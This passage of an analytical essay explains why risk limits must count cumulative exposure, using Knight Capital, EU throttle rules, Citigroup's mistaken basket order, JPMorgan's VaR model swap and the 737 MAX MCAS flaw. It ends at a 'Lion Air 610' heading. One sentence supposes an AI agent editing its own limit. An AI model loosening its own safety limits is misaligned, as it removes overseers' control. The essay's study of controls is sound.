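One firm that commented on the SEC's draft rule asked to let brokers measure their exposure by adding up completed trades. Its controls would have blocked new orders and cancelled open ones only after completed trades had passed the limit. The SEC required brokers to count orders as they are entered, including those that have not yet led to a trade.

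A limit that counts orders can stop a faulty program sooner than one that counts completed trades. Suppose a program sends 1,000 faulty orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. It commits $6,000 per order, or $6 million a second, and if nobody detects the problem for two minutes, it sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million. Suppose also that the broker has a $2 million limit and hears about completed trades one second late. A limit on completed trades would let $6 million of orders reach the exchanges before its count changed, while a limit on orders would block the 334th order, a third of a second after the fault began.

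Knight had position limits for some of its trading groups, but those limits did not count open orders. An open order is a commitment because another trader can accept it before the broker cancels it. Zillow's signed contracts to buy homes were also commitments.

Counting every order in full would greatly overstate the risk of trading strategies that place many orders and complete only a few, and would block harmless trading. The SEC therefore allowed brokers to discount open orders using a model of how likely the orders are to lead to trades, provided the brokers keep checking the model's accuracy. The discount can be dangerous in a malfunction. If 5% of a firm's orders normally lead to trades, the firm might count each $6,000 order as $300. A $2 million limit would then let through about $40 million of open orders, and a fault that made all of them trade would leave the firm with 20 times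 the exposure it had planned for.

### Where to put the counter

Power Peg's counter failed because it was part of the program it was supposed to restrain. Programmers moved it for reasons unrelated to Power Peg, which removed the limit on every order with no visible effect for seven years. A separate program between SMARS and the exchanges would have kept its own total regardless of changes to SMARS's code. The SEC faulted Knight for lacking adequate controls at that point and suggested comparing the orders that left SMARS with those that had entered it. This comparison would have shown a customer's order for 1,000 shares turning into orders for many thousands.

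The market access rule also requires a broker that lets customers trade through its connection to keep "direct and exclusive" control of the limits. SEC staff explain in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) that only the broker may adjust the limits during the day, and that any outside supplier of the control software must be independent of the customer. These requirements protect the broker against a customer who wants a higher limit, but they help less when the broker trades for itself, because the firm that sets the limit is then also the one that wants to trade.

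Separate counters can also share one limit without communicating. The SEC said a broker with a $1 million limit for a customer who trades on five exchanges may allow $200,000 on each, but may not transfer unused allowance from one exchange to another. This keeps the total within $1 million. The drawback is that a customer who wants to trade $300,000 on a single exchange has to stop at $200,000, even if the other $800,000 of the limit is unused.

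### What a working stop would have saved

At the average pace of that morning, Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second. The 33 Account would have reached its $2 million limit in less than one second, so almost all of the remaining risk depends on how far positions would have grown past the limit before orders stopped. Knight's loss was about 6.9% of its gross positions. If that rate had also applied to smaller positions, the losses would have been roughly as follows.

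| Delay between reaching the limit and stopping | Gross positions at the stop | Loss at 6.9% |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2 million | $140,000 |
| 1 second | $4.5 million | $300,000 |
| 10 seconds | $27 million | $1.8 million |
| 1 minute | $150 million | $10 million |
| 5 minutes | $740 million | $51 million |
| No stop (what happened) | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

A block that adds up orders before releasing them would come close to the first row of the table. One that relied on the 33 Account would do worse, because that account received trades only after they had happened. One linked to PMON would do worse still, because PMON had delays under heavy trading. The table also uses an average pace, and the orders probably came faster after the failed repair.

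The 6.9% is probably too high for a small position, because Knight's own trades helped move prices against it. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading during the 45 minutes, and the price moved by more than 10%. Two million dollars spread over 154 stocks is about $13,000 in each, which would hardly have moved prices.

A limit on positions does not strictly limit losses, because blocking new orders leaves existing positions open while their prices keep changing. Knight could lose no more than the full value of shares it had bought, but there was no ceiling on the price it might have to pay to buy back shares it had sold. If every position had moved 10% against Knight before it could close them, it would have lost $200,000 on $2 million of positions.

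Knight handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares, so a firm-wide threshold would have had to be far higher than $2 million. But even a $500 million threshold would have taken effect after about three and a half minutes and left a loss of around $35 million at the same rate. It would also have held up genuine customer orders until somebody found the fault, a serious drawback for a router that carried at least 1% of the country's share trading. The SEC suggested early warnings as a broker approaches its threshold, which would give staff a chance to act before orders are blocked.

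### Enforcement since Knight

The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty against Knight, which had by then combined with another trading firm, GETCO. It was the SEC's first action under the market access rule. Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to examine, among other things, whether firm-wide thresholds were automatically linked to order entry.

The rule remains in force, but it lets each broker choose its own thresholds. SEC staff said a broker should be able to show why it picked a figure and how that figure meaningfully limits its exposure. The rule also differs from an exposure cap in that the broker must reject orders above the threshold but need not conduct a review before trading resumes. A threshold that counts only open orders and current positions limits only outstanding exposure. A faulty program that bought $2 million of shares and sold them at a 0.5% loss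 every second would never exceed a $2 million limit, but it would lose $27 million in 45 minutes.

The closest thing to a review comes when a trader asks for a higher limit during the day. A hard block does little if the trader can raise the limit whenever it gets in the way. The *Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, describes firms that raised thresholds without approval or a recorded reason, or had no procedure to make sure that temporary increases ended. Others set unreasonable capital thresholds for their trading desks, or relied on several separate controls without considering the total.

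Enforcement continued in 2026. Cboe, which runs several US exchanges, lists a 5 August settlement with UBS Securities under the rule but gives no details of the conduct. FINRA (2026) reported that in February the broker Instinet agreed to fines totalling $1.2 million without admitting or denying the findings. Much of that case concerned poor surveillance for market manipulation, but it also involved limits on customers' credit, the counterpart of the capital thresholds for a broker's own trading. Instinet had automatic controls on each client's total. Because of a coding issue, they did not stop orders over the limit when one of its traders manually chose where to send the order and included instructions for dividing it among accounts.

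Unlike Knight, Instinet had connected its limits to order entry, but orders sent by one route bypassed them. Checking that a limit exists, or that it blocks an ordinary order, would not reveal such a gap. FINRA advises brokers to test regularly whether their hard blocks work, and for Instinet a useful test would have been to send an order that exceeded the limit through every route its traders could use.

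## Europe's limit on repeated trading and Citigroup's mistaken order

European law requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have their trading systems switch off automatically after a set number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated member of staff turns them back on. This is a stronger limit than the US market access rule, which does not make brokers stop for a review when they reach a threshold. The European limit is in Article 15 of Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which covers the checks a firm must make before an order reaches an exchange.

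### What Article 15 requires

The article's first paragraph lists four controls. Price collars block orders at prices outside a set range. Maximum order values and maximum order volumes block orders that are unusually large in money or number of shares. A limit on messages keeps a firm from flooding an exchange with new, amended and cancelled orders. Under the second paragraph, firms must include every order in these calculations as soon as they send it, so an order counts before anyone has traded against it.

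The third paragraph contains the limit on repeated executions, which the regulation calls a throttle. The fourth tells firms to set limits on market and credit risk that suit their capital, strategy, experience and tolerance for risk. They must adjust these limits when changes in price or liquidity alter the effect of their orders on the market. (Liquidity is the ease with which traders can buy or sell without moving the price.)

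The fifth paragraph requires a firm to block orders from traders who lack permission to trade an instrument, and any order that could breach the firm's own risk thresholds. Where appropriate, the firm must also control its exposure to each client, instrument, trader or desk, or across the whole business. These limits reflect the firm's potential losses better than a count of executions does, but the article does not require a review when the firm reaches a limit.

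The sixth paragraph lets a firm send an order that its controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. Risk managers must verify the request and a designated person must authorise it.

### A cap on the number of executions

The throttle is close to a pure exposure cap. The count rises with every execution, closing a position does not lower it, and the article specifies no time after which it resets. The system stops at the limit even if every trade so far has been good. However, the article does not require the designated person to examine the system before re-enabling it, so a firm could comply by having that person simply switch it back on.

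The throttle also counts trades regardless of their size. Suppose a firm sets it at 1,000 executions and its trades average €5,000, so the system normally stops after €5 million. If a fault raises the average to €500,000, the system will trade €500 million before it stops. If the firm's maximum order value is €1 million, the system can trade at most €1 billion between restarts, 200 times the normal amount. A cap of €5 million on the total value traded would stop the faulty system after ten trades.

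What a firm counts as one execution also matters. The regulation refers to the number of times a strategy "has been applied", and one application can produce many orders. The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises large UK banks and investment firms, describes an example at Citigroup's London broker in its *Final Notice* (2024). In May 2021, a client sent the broker an order for one stock, and the broker's software began sending about 600 small orders a second to an exchange. The exchange noticed at 14:27. By 14:45, when Citigroup's technicians had cancelled the client's order, the software had generated 1,066,493 small orders.

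A limit of 1,000 orders would have stopped the software in less than two seconds. But a firm that treated the client's order as a single application of its strategy would have recorded a count of only one.

Citigroup had a control against duplicate orders, but it was off. Four months earlier, the business had asked technicians to disable some checks that another system already performed, and a software bug disabled the duplicate-order control as well. The staff who monitored the software received no alert, because the alert would have come from the disabled control.

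### ESMA's guidance on the limits

In 2022 Nordic share prices fell suddenly and soon recovered in a flash crash. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's financial markets regulator, followed up in 2024 by examining, with national regulators, how firms applied pre-trade controls. Most firms had built the controls into their trading and risk management. But their practices were "often divergent and not always robust", according to ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), a non-binding document that tells national regulators what to expect from firms.

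ESMA lets a firm omit the throttle if its strategies do not involve pre-set repeated execution, or if its other controls achieve the same goal. The firm must justify the omission in its annual self-assessment. Omitting the throttle just because a strategy isn't designed to repeat itself would be risky, since a malfunction can make a program keep repeating an action, as Knight Capital's router did.

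Firms can also weaken the throttle by counting their trading as many separate strategies. ESMA warns that some may claim to have thousands, which makes testing and supervision harder. A firm with 100 strategies, each limited to 1,000 executions, can make 100,000 executions before all of them stop.

ESMA considers hard blocks compulsory under the regulation. Traders must not be able to get past one by obtaining someone else's consent or by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones. Changing the limit requires a thorough review that involves risk managers and compliance staff. Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders at Citigroup's London broker made about 985 changes to the maximum size in a system that quoted prices to clients. Only 31 of these changes were increases. Company policy required approval for the changes, but the traders were unaware of this and did not obtain it.

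ESMA strongly recommends soft blocks at lower thresholds to warn traders and monitoring staff before an order reaches a hard limit. It suggests that overriding a soft block should take a little effort, for example by having the trader type in the order again.

When an algorithm splits a large order into many small ones, ESMA's briefing also expects the firm to apply its limits to the original order as well as to the pieces. The firm should also keep a running total of the pieces, which Knight's old code no longer did. If a client wants 10,000 shares and the algorithm buys 100 at a time, the 101st purchase should fail.

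Firms should base their limits on data and record their reasoning. Some now use AI, including generative models, to produce trading signals that conventional software turns into orders, often with no human involved. ESMA asks these firms to consider the full range of signals when they set limits, and warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a large, untested change. Past orders are a poor guide to what a system will do after such a change, so a firm would do better to start from the amount it can afford to lose.

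Firms should also record how often each control triggers and, ideally, what staff found each time. A limit that never triggers may be too high to matter, and traders may have learned to ignore one that triggers every day. ESMA expects written procedures for following up events such as a triggered throttle. These procedures partly provide the review that Article 15 leaves out.

### $58 million entered as $444 billion

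The Nordic flash crash happened on the morning of 2 May 2022, while Citigroup's London broker was selling shares across Europe by mistake. A trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge part of a client's trade. A tool for building baskets of shares was unavailable, so the trader entered the order directly in the order system. The trader made the first error by typing 58 million in the box for the number of index units instead of the box for their value. One unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

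The trader checked the total in a field that relied on an outside price feed. The feed was down and the system had substituted a price of −1, so the field showed −58,000,000, which looked like the intended sale. Other fields on the screen showed the true value.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. The list mixed 65 hard-block messages with 646 soft warnings, and the trader could either override all the soft warnings or cancel everything. The trader overrode them, then clicked "OK" on a final box showing that the remaining orders were worth about $196 billion.

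The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, traces the orders through Citigroup's systems.

| Stage | Number of stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks in the order system | 58 | $248 billion |
| Refused by the electronic trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Passed to the trading algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
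| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | 283, in part | $1.4 billion |

The first two sets of controls together blocked $255 billion, though the second set's seven refusals were due to missing data and markets closed for the holiday. The algorithm worked as Citigroup expected. A cap on the value of outgoing orders would still have helped, because it applies whether a person or a program made the mistake.

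### Why no hard block rejected the basket

Citigroup's hard blocks applied to each stock separately, with limits of $2 billion or 200 million shares. The average order in the basket was about $1.3 billion, so most orders passed. With 349 stocks, a basket of almost $700 billion could in principle have stayed within the $2 billion limit for each stock.

Citigroup introduced a hard block on the value of a whole basket at its New York desk in 2013. The limit was $4 billion in May 2022, but the company had never added the block to the London desk's system. London had only a soft block, at $100 million. The basket triggered the soft block, but the system could not calculate the total without the price feed, so the warning showed only that the total was unavailable. The trader would have had to scroll to the bottom of the list to read it. A system that cannot calculate the value of an order should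 reject it, since the value may be enormous.

Another hard block limited each order to 95% of the stock's average daily trading volume. The FCA found that this block would have cancelled the entire basket, but Citigroup applied it only to orders that bypassed its trading algorithms. Instinet's controls had a similar gap. An outside reviewer later found that Citigroup had tested its systems one by one without following trades from one system to the next.

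A throttle might have done little, because a count of baskets rises by one whether the basket is worth $444 billion or $58 million. The throttle could have stopped the sales only if it counted the small orders that the algorithm sent afterwards.

Within two weeks Citigroup added the $4 billion block in London and cut the limit for each stock to $250 million. The new block would have stopped the mistake of 2 May, but its threshold is still about 70 times the order the trader meant to place. It also applies to each basket separately, so two mistaken $3 billion baskets would both pass. Citigroup would need a limit on the desk's total exposure to stop the second one.

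### Fourteen minutes to cancel

The algorithm sold the shares in small pieces scheduled over the whole day. It started at 08:56:40, and by 09:10:30 it had sold $1.4 billion, less than 1% of the amount it had received. European shares outside the UK still fell to just over 4% below their previous close within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million. If the algorithm had sent the orders all at once, the trader would have had almost no time to cancel.

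Four controls suspended most of the orders during trading. One of them, which suspended only eight orders, was meant to halt sales of a stock once its price had moved 15% since the order arrived. Citigroup had raised this threshold from 5% in March 2020, when the pandemic unsettled markets, and had not reviewed it since.

The people monitoring the orders made little use of the extra time. The usual monitoring team was on leave, and its substitutes did not escalate 284 alerts about large orders. The substitutes called other trading desks and checked the news to find out why the market was falling. Another team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, and that team sent its first email 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order.

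The PRA reports that the trader discovered the mistake at 09:07 while checking a junior colleague's booking, and needed several attempts to cancel. By then, orders worth $24.6 billion could still have traded. If Citigroup had sold all of those shares at the same 3.4% loss as the shares it did sell, it would have lost about another $840 million. The loss would probably have been greater, because larger sales push prices down further. At the morning's average pace, a hard stop at $100 million of completed sales would have taken effect after about a minute.

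The two regulators fined the broker a total of £61.6 million. The PRA's fine also covered weaknesses going back to 2018. In August 2020, Citigroup's own auditors reported that nobody was checking whether traders had good reason to override soft blocks.

### When many firms stop together

Strict limits could cause a different kind of crash. Other traders rely on market makers, firms that continually offer to buy and sell. If a falling market pushes many of them to their limits at once, sellers will find few buyers and prices will fall further.

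Something similar happened in the United States on 6 May 2010. According to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a mutual fund group began a program at 2:32 p.m. to sell $4.1 billion of futures on the S&P 500 share index. It was set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, who trade at great speed by computer, passed contracts among themselves, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster.

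These traders seldom held more than 3,000 to 4,000 contracts. They had bought about 3,300 when the program started selling, and they sold about 2,000 of them in three minutes as prices fell. Limits on outstanding exposure can have the same effect, because a firm near its limit may have to sell before it can buy again.

At about 2:45 the trouble spread to individual shares. Many firms' automated systems paused because prices had moved past preset thresholds. The firms had designed these pauses to let staff assess the market before trading resumed, which is also the purpose of an exposure cap. Staff worried about faulty data, position limits and a catastrophe they might not yet have heard about. Some firms resumed trading but offered less attractive prices, and a significant number withdrew completely. A few shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more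 than 20,000 trades.

Exposure caps would probably have triggered together too, even though they respond to a firm's own trading rather than to prices, as those pauses did. Volume in many stocks rose nearly tenfold, and a firm whose own trading rose as much would use up an hour's worth of executions in about six minutes. Article 15, which requires firms to adjust their risk limits for liquidity, could add to the problem. If firms all tighten their limits when liquidity falls, they will be able to buy less when sellers most need buyers.

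### Whether AI makes this more likely

AI trading systems might stop trading or sell at the same time more often than older software if they interpret markets in the same way. *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets* (2026) argues that similar systems can share blind spots that show only under stress, and that markets become fragile well before the systems are identical. A model in *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) predicts that market makers will withdraw suddenly as more money follows trends, and will return only after that amount falls well below the level at which they left.

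Some evidence counts against this worry. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes an experiment by Hansen and Lee, who gave language models a test of herding that researchers had first run on financial professionals. The models followed their private information 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. But the paper also argues that agents can start moving together if they defer to one another more under stress, even when they have nothing else in common. Good results in ordinary conditions would not rule out herding of this kind.

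### Pausing the market and staggering the limits

Stopping buyers and sellers together is one way to avoid a one-sided withdrawal. At 2:45:28 during the 2010 crash, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically paused trading in the S&P 500 futures for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise, even though the fund's program continued selling until about 2:51. The timing suggests that the pause helped, though a single case can't show how much. US regulators then introduced pauses for individual shares across all exchanges. FOW's *Circuit breakers come into force on US stocks and options* quotes Mary Schapiro, then the SEC's chair, as saying the rules would "ensure that all markets pause simultaneously".

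A market-wide pause may start too late, or not at all. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, simulated a market with 400 AI agents. When the agents sold in response to falling prices, they deepened a crash the size of the one in 2010 from 9.2% to 17.3%. In other runs, a single fake headline caused a crash every time, but the pause that US exchanges use for large stocks never started in 300 runs. Automatic halts and hard loss limits outside the AI models removed both effects.

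This is good evidence for stopping individual systems that are panic selling. It is weaker evidence for stopping market makers, whose withdrawal can itself cause prices to fall. Market makers could set their limits at different levels so that fewer stop at once, but that alone may not be enough. In passages quoted by the financial news site Benzinga, the CFTC and SEC staffs noted that firms already based their pauses on different combinations of market signals, but many still paused together in 2010.

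Firms can shorten their time out of the market by starting a review before they reach the limit and having enough people ready to finish it. In 2010, some firms switched to manual trading but could handle only some of their usual stocks. Citigroup's monitoring desk in London had had an unfilled post for a year when its staff went on leave on a bank holiday in May 2022.

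## JPMorgan's limit measured by its own model

Europe's throttle counts trades regardless of their size. JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, used a finer measure for its Chief Investment Office, limiting the loss that a statistical model predicted for a bad day. In January 2012, while the office was over its limit, the bank replaced the model. The new model's estimate was half as large, so the office was back under its limit without having sold anything. The office's traders went on to lose about $6.2 billion.

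People chose these trades, but a model calculated how much of the limit they had used. An automated system with a limit of this kind would have the same weakness.

### Value at risk

Value at risk (VaR) is a model's estimate of the loss that a portfolio will rarely exceed. JPMorgan's limits used a one-day VaR at 95% confidence. If the VaR is $95 million and the model is right, the portfolio will lose more than $95 million on about one trading day in 20. VaR doesn't measure how much more it could lose on those days.

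For a single holding whose daily price changes follow a normal distribution, the formula is:

**VaR = position × daily volatility × 1.645**

Volatility here is the standard deviation of the daily price change. A £1 billion position with a volatility of 1% has a VaR of £16.45 million. VaR lets a bank compare government bonds with risky shares on one scale and, unlike a simple total, it accounts for positions that offset one another.

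Suppose a trading desk has a VaR limit of £16.45 million, so it can hold £1 billion of this asset. The bank then adopts a new model that wrongly puts the volatility at 0.5%. The limit stays the same, but the desk can now hold £2 billion. If the price falls by 10%, it loses £200 million instead of £100 million. The position the limit allows grows in proportion to the model's underestimate of volatility. The new model has therefore doubled s, the largest loss per unit of measured exposure in the earlier loss bound, even though the cap hasn't changed.

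A model that overestimates risk is likely to be corrected sooner than one that underestimates it, because traders complain when an overestimate stops them from trading.

The limit can also loosen without any error. Models usually estimate volatility from recent prices, so a calm year lowers the VaR and allows larger positions. When volatility returns, the desk is suddenly over its limit and may have to sell into a falling market.

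### How the office got back under its limit

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested deposits the bank had not lent out. One of its portfolios, run from London, traded credit derivatives, which work like insurance against companies failing to pay their debts. Better Markets' *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss* (2013) explains that one of the traders, Bruno Iksil, became known as the London Whale because his bets were big enough to move markets.

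A March 2013 report on the losses by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that the portfolio's net notional size, a measure of the face value of its contracts, grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion three months later. The bank had told the office to reduce its risk as measured for capital rules. Selling would have been expensive, so the traders bought positions meant to offset the ones they had. In a model that allows for offsetting, a portfolio can triple in size while its measured risk falls.

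In mid-January 2012 the portfolio's VaR pushed the whole bank over its limit of $125 million. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, and the bank's chief risk officer approved a temporary increase to $140 million, due to end on 31 January. The new model took effect on 30 January and cut the office's VaR from $132 million to $66 million, below the office's own limit of $95 million.

The model change mattered far more than the increase that Dimon approved. A $95 million limit under the new model was equivalent to about $190 million under the old one. The bank could have prevented this by running both models on the same portfolio and converting the limit to the new scale. The converted limit would have been about $47.5 million, and the office would still have exceeded it by 39%.

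### Copying, pasting and dividing by the wrong number

A mathematician in the office designed the new model, and the employee who ran it reported to him. *The Importance of Excel* (2013), a blog post, quotes the bank's own task force report on the model. Staff had to copy data by hand from one spreadsheet to another. The bank's Model Review Group noticed this and other problems but approved the model anyway and said the office should automate it. The task force found that the group had been under pressure to finish its review quickly. After the losses, the group discovered that nobody had automated the model and found further errors.

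One error was in the calculation of the relative change in default rates implied by market prices. The designer meant to divide the change by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum. The sum is twice the average, so every result was half what it should have been. For example, if a rate rose from 2.0% to 2.2%, the spreadsheet would divide the 0.2-point change by 4.2% instead of 2.1% and get 4.8% instead of 9.5%. The task force thought the error had probably halved the measured volatility and so lowered the VaR.

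The error may not have caused the whole drop. The office had believed that the old model overstated its risk and expected lower figures from the new one. But in May 2012 the bank went back to the old model and corrected the office's published average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. By April 2013, according to Better Markets, the bank had used at least four models for this portfolio in 15 months. Each change of model could alter which positions a fixed limit allowed.

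### More than 330 breaches

The office had other limits, and breaches of them gave plenty of warning, but the trading continued. The Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of its limits and warning levels between January and April 2012. Many of these probably came from a limit that stayed exceeded for weeks, so the count exaggerates how many separate decisions the bank got wrong.

One limit capped how much the office would lose for each small rise in the cost of insuring companies' debts. The office exceeded it by about 100% in January and by more than 1,000% in mid-April. Staff argued that the measure was misleading because it added up positions without allowing for how they offset one another. The criticism was fair, but the traders had misjudged how their positions would move together and offset one another.

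Another of the bank's models estimated in early March that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year. A risk manager in the office dismissed the figure as "garbage". It was very close to the final loss, though partly by luck, since the model was estimating a loss so extreme that it should almost never happen. Part of JPMorgan's trouble was that its two models disagreed enormously, and the one with the lower estimate determined whether the office was within its VaR limit.

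JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), a set of slides for investors, called the Chief Investment Office's judgment, execution and escalation of problems in early 2012 "poor". The office's risk committee seldom met, and some of its risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge the traders. Its chief risk officer, who was new early that year, was still learning the job while the positions grew.

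The head of the office stopped the trading on 23 March. By the bank's corrected figures, the portfolio lost about $1.4 billion in the first quarter, and more than three-quarters of the total loss came after the stop. The positions were too large to sell quickly, and the bank needed the rest of the year to remove most of the risk. The bank needed a limit on position size because a VaR limit assumes that a bank can close a position in a day or so.

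### Limits that do not depend on the bank's model

The simplest alternative is a limit on gross position size, the measure Knight used for its 33 Account. A spreadsheet error in a risk model cannot change this measure, and an offsetting position uses up more of the limit instead of freeing room.

If JPMorgan had capped the London portfolio's net notional size at $75 billion, about 50% more than at the start of 2012, the portfolio would have stopped at less than half its eventual $157 billion, even though a net limit is less strict than a gross one. The actual loss was about 4% of the eventual size, and the same rate on $75 billion would be $3 billion. The loss might have been lower than that, because a smaller position is easier to sell.

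Bank regulators use similar limits for whole banks. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards, introduced three after the 2008 financial crisis:

- The leverage ratio requires a bank to have Tier 1 capital, mostly shareholders' money, worth at least 3% of its total exposures, however safe they are.
- The large exposures limit caps what a bank can have at stake with any one counterparty at 25% of its Tier 1 capital, or 15% when both are among the world's most important banks.
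- The output floor applies to risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more. A bank that uses its own models cannot report a total below 72.5% of what the regulators' standard formulas give.

The floor would have limited the effect of an error like JPMorgan's if the error had affected a whole bank. Suppose the standard formulas give £100 billion of risk-weighted assets and the bank's models give £80 billion. If a mistake halves the models' figure to £40 billion, the bank still has to hold capital against £72.5 billion, which is 72.5% of the standard figure.

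The rules differ by jurisdiction:

| | Leverage ratio | Exposure to one counterparty | Output floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | 3% for large banks, with an addition for the most important | 25% of Tier 1 capital, 15% between the most important banks | None, but the largest banks must meet the stricter of two calculations |
| EU | 3% since 2021, with an addition for the most important banks | 25%, or 15% between the most important banks | 55% in 2026, rising to 72.5% in 2030 |
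| UK | 3.25% for major banks, leaving out central bank deposits | 25%, or 15% between the most important banks | Due to start at 60% in January 2027 and reach 72.5% in 2030 |

The US arrangement is stricter in principle than a 72.5% floor. Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements For Banks* (2026) explains that the largest banks calculate their capital ratios with both standard formulas and their own models, and must meet the stricter result. A bank's model therefore can't lower its requirement below the standard one. If JPMorgan had treated its two risk estimates this way, the $6.3 billion figure would have applied.

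In March 2026 US regulators proposed to drop the model-based calculation and use a single, more detailed set of standard rules. Mondaq's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) says the new charges for market and operational risk are meant to avoid the uncertainty and volatility of model-based methods. The largest banks would still have to meet the leverage ratio, according to Mondaq's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms To Capital Requirements* (2026). Comments closed on 18 June, and the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026) still described the rules as proposals on 21 July. Under the change, a bank's model could no longer understate its capital needs in that calculation, but regulators would lose a second estimate that is sometimes higher than the standard one. Holland & Knight report that the whole package would reduce the highest-quality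 capital the largest banks must hold by up to an estimated 4.8%.

None of these rules would have stopped the London trades. JPMorgan had about $150 billion of Tier 1 capital, enough to support $5 trillion of exposures at 3%, and only about $2.3 trillion of total assets, so another $157 billion of exposure would have made little difference. The traders were betting on indices covering more than 100 companies, so the limit on a single counterparty would not have helped much either. The output floor applies to the bank's total, where an error in one portfolio can go unnoticed. A bank needs a size limit on any desk it wants to contain.

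### Why crude limits can encourage risk

The main objection to crude limits is that they treat safe and risky assets alike. Under the leverage ratio, a bank needs £3 of capital for £100 of government bonds and the same £3 for £100 of loans to struggling companies. The loans pay more interest, so a bank at its limit has a reason to sell the bonds and make the loans. A trader with a limit on face value can also take more risk without exceeding it, by choosing contracts that last longer or swing more in price.

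Regulators reply that the leverage ratio is a backstop that works alongside risk-based rules. Suppose a bank has £100 billion of safe mortgages, which the risk-based rules count at 20% of their value. At the Basel minimum of 6% of risk-weighted assets, the bank needs £1.2 billion of Tier 1 capital. The leverage ratio raises this to £3 billion. The bank can then replace some mortgages with business loans, which count in full, without needing more capital. But once it has replaced £37.5 billion, the risk-based requirement also reaches £3 billion, and every further swap requires more capital. Under the leverage ratio alone, the bank could replace all £100 billion without needing more capital.

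The trading desk in the earlier example could combine its limits in the same way. If it had a gross limit of £1.2 billion as well as its VaR limit, it could hold only £1.2 billion under the faulty model, instead of £2 billion. If the desk moved into an asset four times as volatile, the VaR limit would cap its position at £250 million with a sound model, while the gross limit alone would allow £1.2 billion. The two limits would give less protection if the model also underestimated the new asset's risk. If it estimated half the true volatility, the desk could hold £500 million of the asset.

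A backstop set too tightly becomes the main limit, which strengthens the objection. US regulators relaxed the extra leverage requirement for the largest banks in November 2025, partly because it discouraged them from holding and trading government bonds. The UK leaves central bank deposits out of its ratio for a similar reason. These changes may be sensible, but they show that people can loosen a crude limit too, as they could by letting an AI agent edit its own limit.

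A change to a limit can be easier to challenge when it is public and has an end date. In April 2020, with markets in turmoil, the US Federal Reserve publicly announced that large banking groups could leave government bonds and central bank deposits out of the leverage ratio until 31 March 2021. Banks lobbied to extend the exemption, but the Fed let it expire.

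## The Boeing 737 MAX and automatic control without a cumulative limit

The Boeing 737 MAX airliner had software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing had limited each movement but not the total, and the limit started afresh each time a pilot corrected what MCAS had done. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, and 346 people died.

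### How MCAS worked

The 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and farther forward. According to a review by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2020), this made the control column feel too light when the aircraft was close to a stall. A wing stalls, and loses lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle. US rules require the column to be harder to pull near a stall, so Boeing added MCAS to restore the feel.

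MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing on the tail. Pilots adjust, or trim, the stabiliser so that the aircraft stays level without a constant push or pull on the column. The column moves the elevators, smaller surfaces on the stabiliser's back edge. If the stabiliser tilts far enough, the elevators can't counteract it.

The original software worked like this:

1. A vane on each side of the nose measured the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. MCAS used only one of the two.
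2. If the angle passed a threshold while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down at 0.27 degrees a second. It stopped after 2.5 degrees at most, or about nine seconds. At higher speeds, where the stabiliser has more effect, it stopped sooner.
3. Either pilot could interrupt the movement and reverse it with an electric trim switch on the control wheel.
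4. Five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS could move the stabiliser again if the sensor still showed a high angle.

Any use of the trim switch reset MCAS, so a pilot who pressed it for one second gave the software the same new allowance as one who restored the trim completely.

### How 2.5 degrees became the whole range

The 2.5 degrees were a per-decision limit, and each new movement started from wherever the stabiliser happened to be. After n full movements:

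**position = starting position − 2.5 × n + the pilots' corrections**

The 737's trim scale runs from 0 units, fully nose-down, to 17, and one unit is about one degree. Suppose the stabiliser starts at 4.6 units, as it did on the second flight that crashed. One full automatic movement takes it to 2.1. If a pilot then presses the switch for two seconds and regains 0.2 units, the next automatic movement can take the stabiliser to the mechanical stop at zero. The sequence takes about 25 seconds.

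With a sensor stuck on a high reading, correcting the trim with the usual switch also set MCAS off again. A pilot who fully restored the trim each time could keep the aircraft level, but would have to repeat the correction every few seconds for the rest of the flight. If the pilot had never touched the switch, MCAS would have moved the trim only once.

### Lion Air 610

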